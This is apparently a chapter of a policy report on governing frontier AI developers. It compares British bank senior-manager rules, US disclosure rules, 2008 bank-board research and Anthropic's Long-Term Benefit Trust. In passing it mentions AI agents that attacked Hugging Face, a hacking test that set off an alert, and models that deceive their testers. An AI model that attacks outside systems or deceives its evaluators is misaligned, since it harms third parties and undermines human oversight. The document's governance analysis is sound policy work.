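- **Competence.** The candidate needs the training and experience for this particular post. An excellent trader may be unqualified to chair a risk committee.
- **Financial soundness.** Regulators look for bankruptcy and unpaid court judgments. They do not require wealth, and the FCA's handbook makes clear that modest means are no bar.

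Suppose a bank wants to appoint a new chair of its risk committee. The process runs as follows:

1. The bank assesses the candidate itself and obtains references from every relevant employer of the past six years.
2. It sends the regulators an application with a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the candidate will answer for. The bank also keeps a map of how its managers' responsibilities fit together.
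3. The regulators review the papers. They interview about 5% of candidates.
4. They approve the candidate, sometimes with conditions or a time limit, or begin a formal refusal. To refuse, they must issue a warning notice and then a decision notice, which the applicant can challenge before a tribunal.

Formal refusals are rare. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected anyone. A bank that expects a refusal can withdraw the application first to spare its candidate a public record of it, and firms probably withdrew some of those 98 for that reason. Other candidates may have taken a different job.

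Regulators also need the power to remove people they have approved. They approved Jes Staley as chief executive of Barclays in 2015, under the previous system. The FCA later fined him £1.8 million and banned him from senior posts because he had approved a letter that misled it about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Upper Tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 but cut the fine to £1.1 million.

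### When a manager is personally liable

Senior managers have a statutory duty of responsibility. To penalise someone under it, a regulator must prove four things:

1. The person was a senior manager at the time.
2. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
3. The person was responsible for managing the activity in which this happened.
4. The person did not take the steps that somebody in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

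Parliament originally required managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but it reversed the burden of proof before the regime began. Even so, the duty is much stricter than the one Boeing's directors faced in Delaware, where shareholders had to show a knowing failure. FCA rules also make the penalty personal by forbidding a firm to pay a manager's fine or insure against it, whereas Boeing's directors paid nothing towards their settlement.

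The statement of responsibilities makes the third element easier to prove. Sam Woods, then head of the PRA, said in 2018 that supervisors would ask which senior manager was "on the hook" for each of their priorities. A statement at an AI developer might make one executive answerable for containing models under test. With such a statement, the OpenAI staff who traced an alert to the hacking test in June 2026 would have known whose decision it was to let the test continue.

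Senior managers are also subject to separate conduct rules, and the PRA used one of them in 2023 to fine Carlos Abarca £81,620. He had been chief information officer of TSB when the bank moved to a new computer system in 2018, and the failed launch locked many customers out of their accounts. The PRA found that he had not done enough to check a supplier's claim to be ready. An AI executive who approves a release based on a reassuring summary is in a similar position.

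But the duty of responsibility would do little at an AI developer under present law, because it applies only if the company has broken a rule. Banks must follow thousands of pages of rules, but no general rule in the United States forbids a release like the one in the earlier example. A legislature would have to set safety requirements for models before it could hold a named person responsible for breaching them.

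### What firms say and what has changed

The PRA's evaluation is fairly positive, mainly because the firms it surveyed viewed the regime favourably. In the survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had brought meaningful improvements in behaviour across the industry. Around 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the 120 or so firms that answered were less than a tenth of those regulated, but a well-chosen sample of that size would be adequate. The more serious problem, which the PRA admits, is that firms were answering questions from their own regulator.

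Employees had less reason to please the PRA, so their answers are better evidence. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked staff at its member firms whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is encouraging, but the survey covered a wider range of staff over those years and had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

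The records on pay and discipline are less encouraging. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported cutting bonuses over nearly 400 serious incidents, but the PRA could not confirm that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent. Firms must also tell regulators when they discipline staff for breaking the conduct rules. The PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers in about four and a half years.

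The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and late 2020, and most of the cases it had finished concerned conduct from before the regime began. The regime is hard to judge by these totals because the PRA runs it mainly through supervision and treats enforcement as an option after significant failures. Managers may be behaving better because they fear a penalty, or the cases may be too hard to prove.

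This evidence does not show whether the regime led British banks to take less dangerous risks, and that effect remains unknown. Researchers would have to compare British banks with similar banks that the regime did not cover, as the study of the Dodd-Frank risk committees did, but Britain applied the regime to all its banks at once. The regime has clearly changed how banks document responsibility, but it is much less certain that it has changed conduct.

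### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the British government proposed to simplify the regime, and it and the regulators set a target of halving the burden on firms. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) states that, after a decade of experience, several statutory requirements do not improve governance or conduct. The evidence again came largely from the industry, as most of the 58 responses were from financial firms and their trade associations, which had an interest in lighter requirements.

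The respondents' best-supported complaint was about certification, the part of the regime for staff below the senior managers. Firms must confirm every year that each of these employees is fit and proper, which at a large bank can mean thousands of assessments. Several said the certificate had become a formality.

In October 2026 the regulators proposed to abolish certification. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports the FCA's estimate that firms spend £434.5 million a year complying with the regime and that the full package of reforms would cut this by about 53%. The largest single saving, £133 million, would come from ending certification.

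The regulators also want fewer senior managers to need their approval. According to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026), firms would only have to notify the regulators of new chairs of the risk, audit, pay and nomination committees and of a new head of internal audit. Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) adds that chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs of boards would still need PRA approval, and predicts about 43% fewer applications. Managers appointed by notification would have the same duties and face the same penalties, and regulators could still insist on approval in exceptional cases.

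Britain may stop vetting the heads of risk committees and internal audit, on whom many AI proposals rely. Some respondents warned the Treasury that a firm might appoint an unsuitable person under pressure from its group's headquarters, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* had a similar concern. That pressure could be much stronger at an AI developer with a controlling shareholder.

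The FCA reported in April 2026 that it was already deciding 94.7% of applications within two months, and the PRA 98%, which weakens the usual complaint that approval delays appointments. The case for ending annual certificates therefore looks stronger than the case for ending approval of committee chairs. The changes depend on a bill that had passed the House of Lords and was before the Commons in late November 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). The regulators hope to publish final rules by the end of June 2027.

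### American rules that require only disclosure

The United States has tried a lighter approach to directors' expertise. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under Section 407, the SEC requires public companies to disclose whether their audit committee has at least one financial expert and, if it has none, to explain why. A company that has an expert must also name that person and state whether they are independent.

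A company can comply without an expert if it explains the absence to investors, but few want to do so. The SEC first proposed a narrow definition that favoured people with direct accounting experience. After companies objected, it broadened the definition to include people who had supervised those who prepare or audit accounts, so a former chief executive can qualify. It also stated that being named an expert does not increase a director's legal liability, because it recognised that candidates might otherwise refuse the title.

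In March 2022 the SEC proposed a similar rule for cybersecurity, which would have required companies to disclose which directors, if any, had expertise in it. It dropped this requirement from its final rules in July 2023. Companies had objected that there were too few qualified people and that boards would feel pressed to recruit a specialist at the expense of broader skills. The SEC accepted that managers handle most cybersecurity work, and that directors with general experience of risk can often oversee them, as they do for other technical subjects. Companies must still describe how the board oversees cyber risk and what relevant expertise their managers have.

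The SEC's reasoning applies only partly to AI. The managers of a frontier developer understand AI, so investors would learn little from disclosure of their expertise, but outside directors may be unable to challenge them. Managers also have a strong reason to prevent a breach of their company's network, because it would hurt the company, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on outsiders. Disclosure would cost little, but the rules for public companies would not apply to a developer that has not sold shares to the public, and investors are a poor audience for a warning about harm to other people.

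### Proposals for AI developers

Fan and Nguyen would require AI experts on the safety committee but let the company choose them. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced models to obtain a licence from an independent body. Officials would examine the company's testing and risk management rather than its individual directors.

The nearest equivalent to the British statement of responsibilities is in the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Signatories promise to define who oversees, manages, monitors and independently checks the most severe risks from their models. The code is voluntary, and the fines in the law behind it apply to companies.

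Personal penalties have had less success. An early version of SB 1047, California's frontier model bill, would have required a senior officer to certify the company's compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Legislators replaced this with an ordinary statement of compliance in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. Britain went further with social media. Under its Online Safety Act of 2023, prosecutors can charge a manager whom a platform has named to answer the regulator's requests for information, if the platform fails to comply and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

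A fit-and-proper test would be harder to apply at an AI developer than at a bank. Regulators can easily check convictions, but disputes about honesty are often harder to settle. A regulator asked to vet Sam Altman after OpenAI's board dismissed him would have had to choose between the directors' view of his candour and the more lenient view of the law firm WilmerHale. There is also no recognised qualification in AI safety, so officials would need to know enough about the field to judge a candidate's expertise themselves.

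Recruitment could suffer too. Firms told the Treasury that personal accountability deters candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. The PRA also heard a concern that banks nominate people who resemble those it has already approved. Such conformity would be a serious problem in a young field that needs dissenters.

The test of financial soundness would probably matter least. It is designed to find people in debt, but for many AI specialists the problem is that much of their wealth is in shares of the company they would oversee.

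### The expert who owns shares

Suppose a researcher spent five years at a frontier developer, left two years ago and still owns $4 million of its shares. She has published respected work on how models deceive their testers. The developer nominates her to its safety committee, and a regulator interviews her.

She easily passes the competence test, and her shares do not count against her on honesty or financial soundness. But she is not independent in the ordinary sense, because her wealth depends on the company. In the earlier example, the company was worth 500 and stood to gain an expected 40, or 8%, from the release. If she votes to hold the model back, she gives up an expected gain of $320,000. Her shares give her a reason to fear a disaster that would ruin the company, but not to count the other 1,500 of harm.

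The New York Stock Exchange's test would exclude her for one more year because of her former job, but after that she could qualify as independent while still holding all her shares.

The most direct remedy is to make her sell her shares. If the company is private, she may need its permission and have to wait for an organised sale, and she could face a large tax bill. American officials who sell assets to avoid a conflict of interest can postpone the capital gains tax, and Congress could extend that relief to safety directors. The developer would then have to pay her in cash, because a new grant of shares would recreate the conflict.

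Conditional approval would suit her case well. A regulator could let her join provided she sells within a year and takes no part in release decisions until then. British regulators can already impose conditions but rarely do, because conditions trigger the same formal notices as a refusal and candidates fear the stigma. The government plans to let firms apply for conditional approval themselves, which would avoid the notices.

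A cooling-off period helps reduce loyalty to former colleagues, but expertise in AI goes out of date quickly. A researcher who left her company in December 2023 and waited three years would never have worked on the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Waiting one year and selling her shares would probably protect the public better than waiting three years and keeping them. A similar wait between leaving the committee and working for the company would stop her from hoping for a job there while she reviews its models.

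Another option is to appoint independent directors who are not AI specialists and give them expert staff. The SEC's view of cybersecurity supports this, and a former judge or hospital regulator may be good at questioning confident people. Three or four analysts, paid by the committee and barred from holding the company's shares, could examine the test results. However, when the analysts and the company's engineers disagreed, lay directors would struggle without at least one colleague who could follow the argument. A committee with one or two scientists who have sold their shares, several lay members and its own staff would address most of these weaknesses.

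### Political use of approval

A government with the power to reject directors could use it for the wrong reasons. In August 2025 President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. The president had no power to dismiss Tan, who kept his job. The demand would have been much harder to resist if Intel had needed approval for its chief executive from a regulator that answered to the White House.

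Officials can also use approval to obtain concessions on other subjects. In July 2025 the Federal Communications Commission approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, which owns CBS, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias in CBS's news coverage. An AI developer could face similar pressure over how its models answer political questions. It would have little time to fight if it could not fill a vacant post.

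The British system has several protections against regulators misusing their power over appointments. The company chooses the candidate, so regulators can't install an ally. Regulators must decide by a statutory deadline, which the government wants to shorten from three months to two, and a candidate can appeal a refusal to an independent tribunal. A law for AI developers should also define dishonesty by court judgments, regulators' findings and documented false statements, because a looser standard such as "reputation" could let regulators reject candidates for their politics.

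These protections work only if a refusal is formal. When a company withdraws its candidate after a discouraging phone call from the regulator, there is no decision to appeal and no published reason. Officials who wanted to block a critic of the government would have a strong incentive to make that call. An AI regulator should therefore have to give written reasons to any candidate it discourages and publish the number of withdrawals each year.

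## Bank boards in the 2008 crisis: did independence and expertise reduce risk?

Vetting directors, or requiring safety experts on a committee, makes sense only if independent and knowledgeable directors make a company safer. The 2008 financial crisis let economists test this idea by comparing the boards that hundreds of banks had in 2006 with the banks' losses over the next two years. The collapse in American mortgage securities hit banks around the world, but some lost nearly all their value while others lost little.

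In the main studies, banks with more independent boards, or with more financial experts among their outside directors, tended to lose more in the crisis. Many people had expected better boards to reduce losses, and Kirkpatrick, in a 2008 OECD report, blamed the crisis "to an important extent" on weak corporate governance. But the studies mostly measure losses to shareholders, and a bank can protect everyone else at its shareholders' expense.

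### How shareholders can gain from a bad bet

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, paid for with 90 of government-insured deposits and 10 of shareholders' money. The bank can keep its assets in safe loans, which will still be worth 100 in a year (ignoring interest), or it can buy securities that have an even chance of being worth 120 or 70.

The securities are a bad investment, because on average they will be worth 95. But if they fall to 70, the shareholders lose only their 10, and the insurance fund pays the depositors the missing 20. The expected values are:

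- for the shareholders, 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15, which is 5 more than they have with the safe loans
- for the insurance fund, −0.5 × 20 = −10

Ordinary lenders would charge a risky bank more interest, but insured depositors and lenders who expect a government rescue have no reason to, a logic the economist Robert Merton set out in 1977. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), a review of research, argues that such guarantees add "a completely different dimension" to the governance of banks. The conflict is otherwise much like the one in the earlier example of a model release, where outsiders suffered most of the harm.

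Managers are often more cautious than shareholders because their careers depend on the bank's survival. A board that is good at making managers serve shareholders may therefore make a bank riskier. Expertise could have the same effect, since a director who understands the securities can see the potential gain from buying them, while a less expert colleague might refuse to buy something she doesn't understand.

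This has limits. A failed bank also loses its future profits, which may be worth more to shareholders than the gamble. Regulators set minimum levels of capital (roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first). Independent directors may also care about regulators and depositors as well as shareholders. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger.

### Independent boards and the cost of raising capital

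In *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012) studied 296 listed banks, insurers and brokerages in 30 countries, all with assets above $10 billion. They counted directors as independent if they were not full-time employees of the firm, a loose definition that would include a former chief executive or a major customer. By this measure, the average firm's board was 82% independent in December 2006.

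These firms' shares lost 29% on average between January 2007 and September 2008. Erkens and colleagues compared firms within the same country, adjusting for industry, size, debt and the previous year's return. Firms with a proportion of independent directors 10 percentage points higher (one more on a board of ten) had returns about 4 percentage points lower.

If independent directors had encouraged risky bets, their firms should have looked riskier before the crisis. Erkens and colleagues tested this with a commercial estimate of each firm's chance of default within a year and with the volatility of its share price from 2004 to 2006. They found no significant link between independence and either measure. However, the estimated link with default risk was imprecise, and the results are consistent with a risk anywhere from about 13% lower to 28% higher for each extra 10 percentage points of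 independence.

The difference appeared during the crisis, when firms with more independent boards raised more capital by selling new shares. This is costly for existing shareholders. Suppose the bank in the example has bought the securities and now sells new shares for 10 in cash. Its assets will be worth either 130 or 80. Shareholders as a group will then have 40 or nothing, which is 20 on average, and the new investors will want half of that for their 10. The old shareholders' stake falls from 15 to 10 and the expected cost to the insurance fund falls from 10 to 5, so the old shareholders have paid to make the bank safer.

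Share prices moved much as this calculation predicts. In the three days around an announcement of new shares, a firm's shares fell about 2.3% relative to the world market, and the price of insurance against its default also fell slightly. When Erkens and colleagues left out the 57 firms that had raised capital, the estimated effect of a 10-point increase in board independence shrank from 4 percentage points to about 1 and was no longer statistically significant.

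They also matched each of those 57 firms with one that had done equally badly up to that point but had raised no capital. One of the 57 left the stock exchange during the crisis, compared with six of the matched firms. The numbers are small, and a firm can leave the exchange because another company buys it. Still, the difference suggests that raising capital helped firms survive. If independent directors pressed their firms to raise capital, the poor returns at those firms are partly a sign that the directors did their job.

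### Shareholder-friendly boards

Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *The credit crisis around the globe*, used a broader measure of boards and reached a less favourable conclusion. According to Todesco, in *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis*, they studied 164 banks from 32 countries, all with assets above $50 billion. Their index measured how well each board's independence, committees, size and transparency served shareholders, so a high score meant what most investors would call good governance.

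Between July 2007 and December 2008, the average bank in the sample lost about 52% of its share value. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did significantly worse. They also cut lending more, which matters beyond the bank because businesses and households depend on those loans.

An earlier draft, *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?* (2009), estimated the size of the effect across 98 banks. Each extra point on its board index, which combined 25 attributes, was associated with a return 5 percentage points lower. The quarter of banks with the worst returns scored about three points higher than the quarter with the best, which would account for roughly 15 of the 71 percentage points between the two groups' returns. Most of the gap came from other factors; banks with more capital, for example, fared much better.

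In the published sample, the quarter of banks that lost most in the crisis had stock returns of 39% in 2006, compared with 26% for the quarter that lost least. Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, interpret this as evidence that some banks took risks that investors rewarded at the time but that later produced unexpectedly large losses. A board that listened to shareholders would have accepted those risks.

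This doesn't prove that the boards knowingly gambled at the public's expense. They may have thought that mortgage securities were a good business, as stock market investors did, and the high returns in 2006 are consistent with either explanation. The right remedy depends on which is true. If directors understood the danger and accepted it because others would pay, the law would need to change whom they serve. If they misjudged it, they needed better information or more sceptical advisers.

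Beltratti and Stulz also disagree with Erkens and colleagues about raising capital. Their 2009 draft had figures on writedowns (reductions in the recorded value of assets) and new capital for 41 banks. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards had larger writedowns but did not raise more capital after adjusting for the size of the writedowns. Erkens and colleagues, using a much larger sample, found that independent boards raised more capital even after the same adjustment. Their result deserves more weight on this point because of the sample size, although the two teams measured different features of boards.

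Large writedowns could also mean that good boards made managers admit losses sooner. Beltratti and Stulz doubted this because banks with shareholder-friendly boards also did worse in the month after Lehman Brothers failed. If those banks had been more open about their losses, investors should have trusted them more during the panic.

Stulz (2012) said in a presentation that there was no theoretical reason to believe better-governed banks take less risk. He reported that banks with shareholder-friendly boards were closer to default in 2006, and asked why Congress had put governance measures in the Dodd-Frank Act at all.

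Some of the clearest evidence that shareholders wanted more risk comes from data on owners rather than directors. Erkens and colleagues found that when institutions such as mutual funds and pension plans owned 10 percentage points more of a firm, its estimated default risk before the crisis was about 14% higher and its return during the crisis was about 3 percentage points lower. The institutions may have pushed managers to take risks, or they may have preferred to buy shares in risky firms.

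### Directors who understood finance

After the crisis, critics complained that too few bank directors understood what their banks were buying. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and performed worse during it. Before the crisis, expertise was weakly linked to better performance.

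Their 2010 draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, used an early version of the sample, covering between 193 and 322 American banks, savings institutions and investment banks a year from 2003 to 2008. Each had more than $1 billion in assets. Independent directors counted as experts if they worked at a financial institution, had a finance job elsewhere, taught finance or a related subject, or invested professionally. In 2008 only 27% of independent directors were experts, and about a quarter of the banks had no independent directors who were. JPMorgan Chase had two experts among its 12 independent directors at the start of the crisis.

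In a draft paper by Minton and colleagues, banks with more experts on their boards had more volatile shares before the crisis, and among larger banks, those with more experts also held less capital. Shares in banks with more experts did better in 2006 and worse in 2007 and 2008. But these banks had not made more property loans, which were among the most dangerous assets of the period. When the researchers controlled for property loans, mortgage securities and deposits, the link between expertise and share returns during the crisis disappeared for the full sample and remained only for the larger banks.

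In the draft, banks with a higher share of independent directors also had less volatile shares before the crisis, even though expertise was associated with more volatility. Minton and colleagues cite two studies with similar findings on independence. Pathan (2009) found that independence was associated with lower risk at American bank holding companies between 1997 and 2004, and Faleye and Krishnan (2010) found that banks with more independent boards were less likely to lend to high-risk borrowers. So independence and expertise may have had opposite effects on risk, at least in the United States. A proposal that asks for independent experts, as Fan and Nguyen's does, could produce some of both effects.

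Banks with more independent boards were also more likely to receive money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the American government's bank rescue of October 2008. This may be because those banks were in worse trouble. It also fits the theory that independent directors took new capital wherever they could find it.

The result on expertise depends partly on how it is defined. Erkens and colleagues counted outside directors with qualifications or experience in accounting or investment, and found no significant link between their number and returns in the crisis. Minton and colleagues mention that Fernandes and Fich (2009), who counted directors' years of banking experience, got results very different from their own. These differences make it hard to claim that expertise in general is dangerous. A former bank examiner and a hedge fund manager both know finance well, but they would probably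 advise a board differently.

Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, also found more risk-taking at banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards. They studied 200 regional cooperative banks in Germany from 2004 to 2009, and the banks with more expertise performed no better. Pressure from the stock market can't explain the result, because these banks belong to their members and have no shares on an exchange. Froneberg and colleagues suggest that the entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident. If so, changing a director's duties would not solve the problem, because an overconfident director can approve a dangerous decision while sincerely trying to protect everyone.

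### Did the boards cause the losses?

Banks choose their own directors, so a bank that already wanted to trade complicated securities might have recruited experts because they understood those securities. Minton and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and add that such a bank might have done even worse without its experts. They used each bank's board from an earlier year to predict its later risk, which helps establish the order of events. But boards changed too little over the period for them to compare individual banks before and after experts joined.

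Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2012) also considered whether powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve whatever they wanted, and concluded that this did not explain their results. The experts seem to have supported the extra risk on their own judgement, or at least were not there only to approve the chief executives' decisions.

Erkens and colleagues, like Beltratti and Stulz, point out that no bank could have chosen its 2006 board because it foresaw the crisis. This is a good answer to the objection that losses shaped the boards, but it doesn't rule out a third factor, such as a complicated business that both required a certain type of board and exposed the bank to mortgage losses. Erkens and colleagues controlled for several possible factors, including board size, the presence of a risk committee and whether the chief executive also chaired the board. With a fuller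 set of board and ownership controls, the estimated effect of a 10-point increase in board independence fell from 4 percentage points to about 3, and the evidence for it weakened.

After a decade of further research, the effectiveness of governance reforms in finance was still under debate, according to IESE Business School's *Will financial reforms really help prevent another financial crisis?* (2018), which describes a review of the evidence by Miguel Duro and Gaizka Ormazábal. Better evidence comes from studying laws that force some companies to change but not similar ones, as in the study of compulsory risk committees at American banks.

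### When outside directors help

*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) studies the effects of American rules introduced in the early 2000s that required companies to have more outside directors. Many companies already had enough, while others had to add some. The study covers companies in general, so it doesn't test the theory about bank guarantees.

The effect of outside directors depended on how hard it was for them to learn about the company. When outsiders joined the board, performance improved if information was easy to get and worsened if it was hard to get. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas's draft, *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, explains that outsiders can keep managers honest when they are well informed, but may push the company into unprofitable decisions when they are badly informed.

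This result is probably the most useful for designing a board, because it identifies a condition that a company can change. It also helps explain why studies that average over all kinds of companies often find no clear benefit from independent directors. The gains at some companies partly offset the losses at others.

### What carries over to AI developers

These studies measured share prices, volatility, capital and writedowns, not accidents. A fall in a bank's share price may hurt only its shareholders. Erkens and colleagues caution that they did not examine how much risk a bank should take. The papers could support the claim that independent directors make companies less safe only if these measures reflect safety.

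The explanation based on loyalty to shareholders applies to AI developers better than the numbers do. AI developers have no deposit insurance, but bankruptcy limits their losses in much the same way. Banks' guarantees removed the main protection against risk-taking, which is that creditors demand more interest from a risky borrower. Victims of a cyberattack by an AI agent never had that protection, because they never agreed to lend the developer money and so can't charge it more for taking risks.

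These studies do not directly test a rule like OpenAI's against considering shareholders' financial interests on safety issues, because no bank in the samples is known to have had one. But if loyal, capable directors took more risk because shareholders benefited, there is a good case for changing directors' duties before adding more experts. The case is weaker if the German result is typical and the problem is overconfidence.

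The financial experts in Minton and colleagues' study were mostly people who had made money in finance or managed it for others. Their nearest counterparts at a frontier developer would be AI engineers, technology executives and venture capitalists, who know the field well and may be enthusiastic about its products. A specialist in how models deceive their testers is more like a bank's risk manager or examiner. The bank studies did not separate such people from other financial experts, so a law should specify experience in finding or controlling dangers rather than ask only for "AI expertise".

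Most of the banks were listed companies under close supervision, with minimum capital requirements and examiners who could read their records. Directors worked within those limits, which may have reduced how much the quality of a board mattered. A frontier developer works under much looser rules, so its board could matter more. Banks from countries with stricter limits on banks' activities did better in the crisis, although Beltratti and Stulz found no evidence that they had been less risky beforehand. They may just have been lucky that the forbidden activities were the ones that collapsed.

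AI developers most resemble the companies where Duchin and colleagues found that outside directors did harm. An outside director can't learn much about an unreleased model from public sources, and the test results often need expert interpretation. Before a developer adds independent directors, it should therefore guarantee them staff and sources of information that don't depend on management. Without these, new directors might block a fairly safe model because of an alarming headline and approve a more dangerous one because management's summary was reassuring.

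## Independent trustees: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can elect and remove three of the company's seven directors and has a large say over a fourth. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. By contrast, shareholders elected the bank directors whose records economists studied after 2008, and shareholders can profit from risks that other people bear.

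### How the trust works

The trust holds one share of Class T stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, Class T carries no economic rights and no vote on most matters, but its holder elects and removes a group of "Class T directors". The trustees vote the share as a unit and cannot sell it.

Anthropic created Class T stock in 2023, when it closed a funding round, and the trust's power grew in steps. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trustees would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. The board later grew to seven. The gradual start gave investors time to get used to the trustees, but it also meant that Anthropic became a leading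 developer before the trustees could elect most of the board.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and, Anthropic says, elect their successors "in consultation with" the company. The founders therefore cannot simply appoint their friends, but if the trustees became too deferential to the company, they would probably choose deferential successors. A trustee who owns no shares could still come to depend on the fee, so it matters how much the trustees earn and who decides it.

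The company must warn the trust before certain major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or the sale of a majority of the shares. The trustees could then ask their directors to oppose the step. Under the safety framework that Anthropic adopted in October 2024 and replaced in February 2026, managers who decided to go ahead with a more capable model also had to send the trust their decision and the reports behind it.

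Under the registration statement, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, they cannot veto a release. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they also cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, although a majority of the board ordinarily could.

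### The trustees and their directors

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Newer members include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs. The original five trustees included two AI safety specialists, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, the researcher who joined OpenAI's safety committee in 2026. Both had left by the spring of 2024. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from that time, complained that nobody had replaced them and that the trust was putting people without a safety background on the board.

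A writer on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, set out who held the seven seats on 7 October 2026, shortly before the company went public:

- Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whom the common shareholders elected
- Yasmin Razavi, whom investors with preferred shares elected
- Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, all in seats that belong to the trust
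- nobody in the trust's fourth seat, which Jay Kreps had left in May

After Kreps resigned, the trust still had the right to choose a majority of the board, but its directors no longer formed one. Their majority seems to have lasted a few weeks, since Narasimhan had joined only in April, about a month before the resignation. The vacancy mattered because Anthropic's charter let the chief executive, Amodei, break ties. Four trust directors could outvote the other three board members, but three could only tie with them, and Amodei would then have decided the vote.

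The trustees could have filled the vacancy themselves, but they left it open for more than four months. Finding a good director can take that long, especially for a company preparing a huge share sale. But critics had complained since 2024 that the trust was slow to use its power, and the vacancy gave them a better example than they had then.

The trust's choices of director are easier to defend than its pace. Anthropic credits Narasimhan with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. A frontier developer probably needs that experience of testing a dangerous product before selling it more than it needs another technology investor. He and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* But neither is an AI specialist, and Narasimhan also runs a large company. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files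 Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems about right.

### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company had raised a record $81.3 billion. Unlike most listings, this one gave outside investors very little new influence over the board, because the seven co-founders jointly hold a share of another special class, Class F, which always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Public investors hold Class A shares, which have one vote each, and strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

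The founders therefore fill the seats that the trust does not. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If a majority cannot agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

Many reports say that the trust elects four of the seven directors, including The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Associated Press described a more complicated arrangement in a story that appeared as La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The seats divide as follows:

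1. The trust elects three directors on its own.
2. Other shareholders elect three, which in practice means the founders.
3. The trust nominates the seventh, but it can neither appoint nor remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the Associated Press expects the founders to control.

The registration statement is accurate but easy to misread. It says the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who form a majority, and "generally" allows for one exception, the seventh seat. Before the listing, loops counted four seats that the trust filled. If both accounts are right, going public ended the trust's independent control of the board.

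Oddly, the trust's own power helped the founders gain influence over the nominating committee, which can reject the trust's nominee. Nasdaq, like the New York exchange, does not require a "controlled company" to have an independent nominating committee. According to The Standard, Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, on the committee.

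If the trust and the committee cannot agree on a name, the seventh seat could stay empty, leaving the board with three directors from each side. It isn't clear whether the chief executive's tie-break survived the listing, but if it did, a deadlock over the seat would favour the founders. A committee member who disliked the trust's candidate would then have little reason to reach an agreement quickly.

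Anthropic could fix this fairly easily by letting the trust fill the seventh seat alone if the committee has not agreed within, say, 60 days, or by requiring the committee's independent members to decide without Daniela Amodei.

The founders can also override the trust on some matters if employees support them, according to thezvi. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters, and these employees' voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Requiring employees' support is a real check, since many of Anthropic's staff joined because they worried about AI. But they also work for the founders, and many own stock that would lose value if the trustees slowed the company down.

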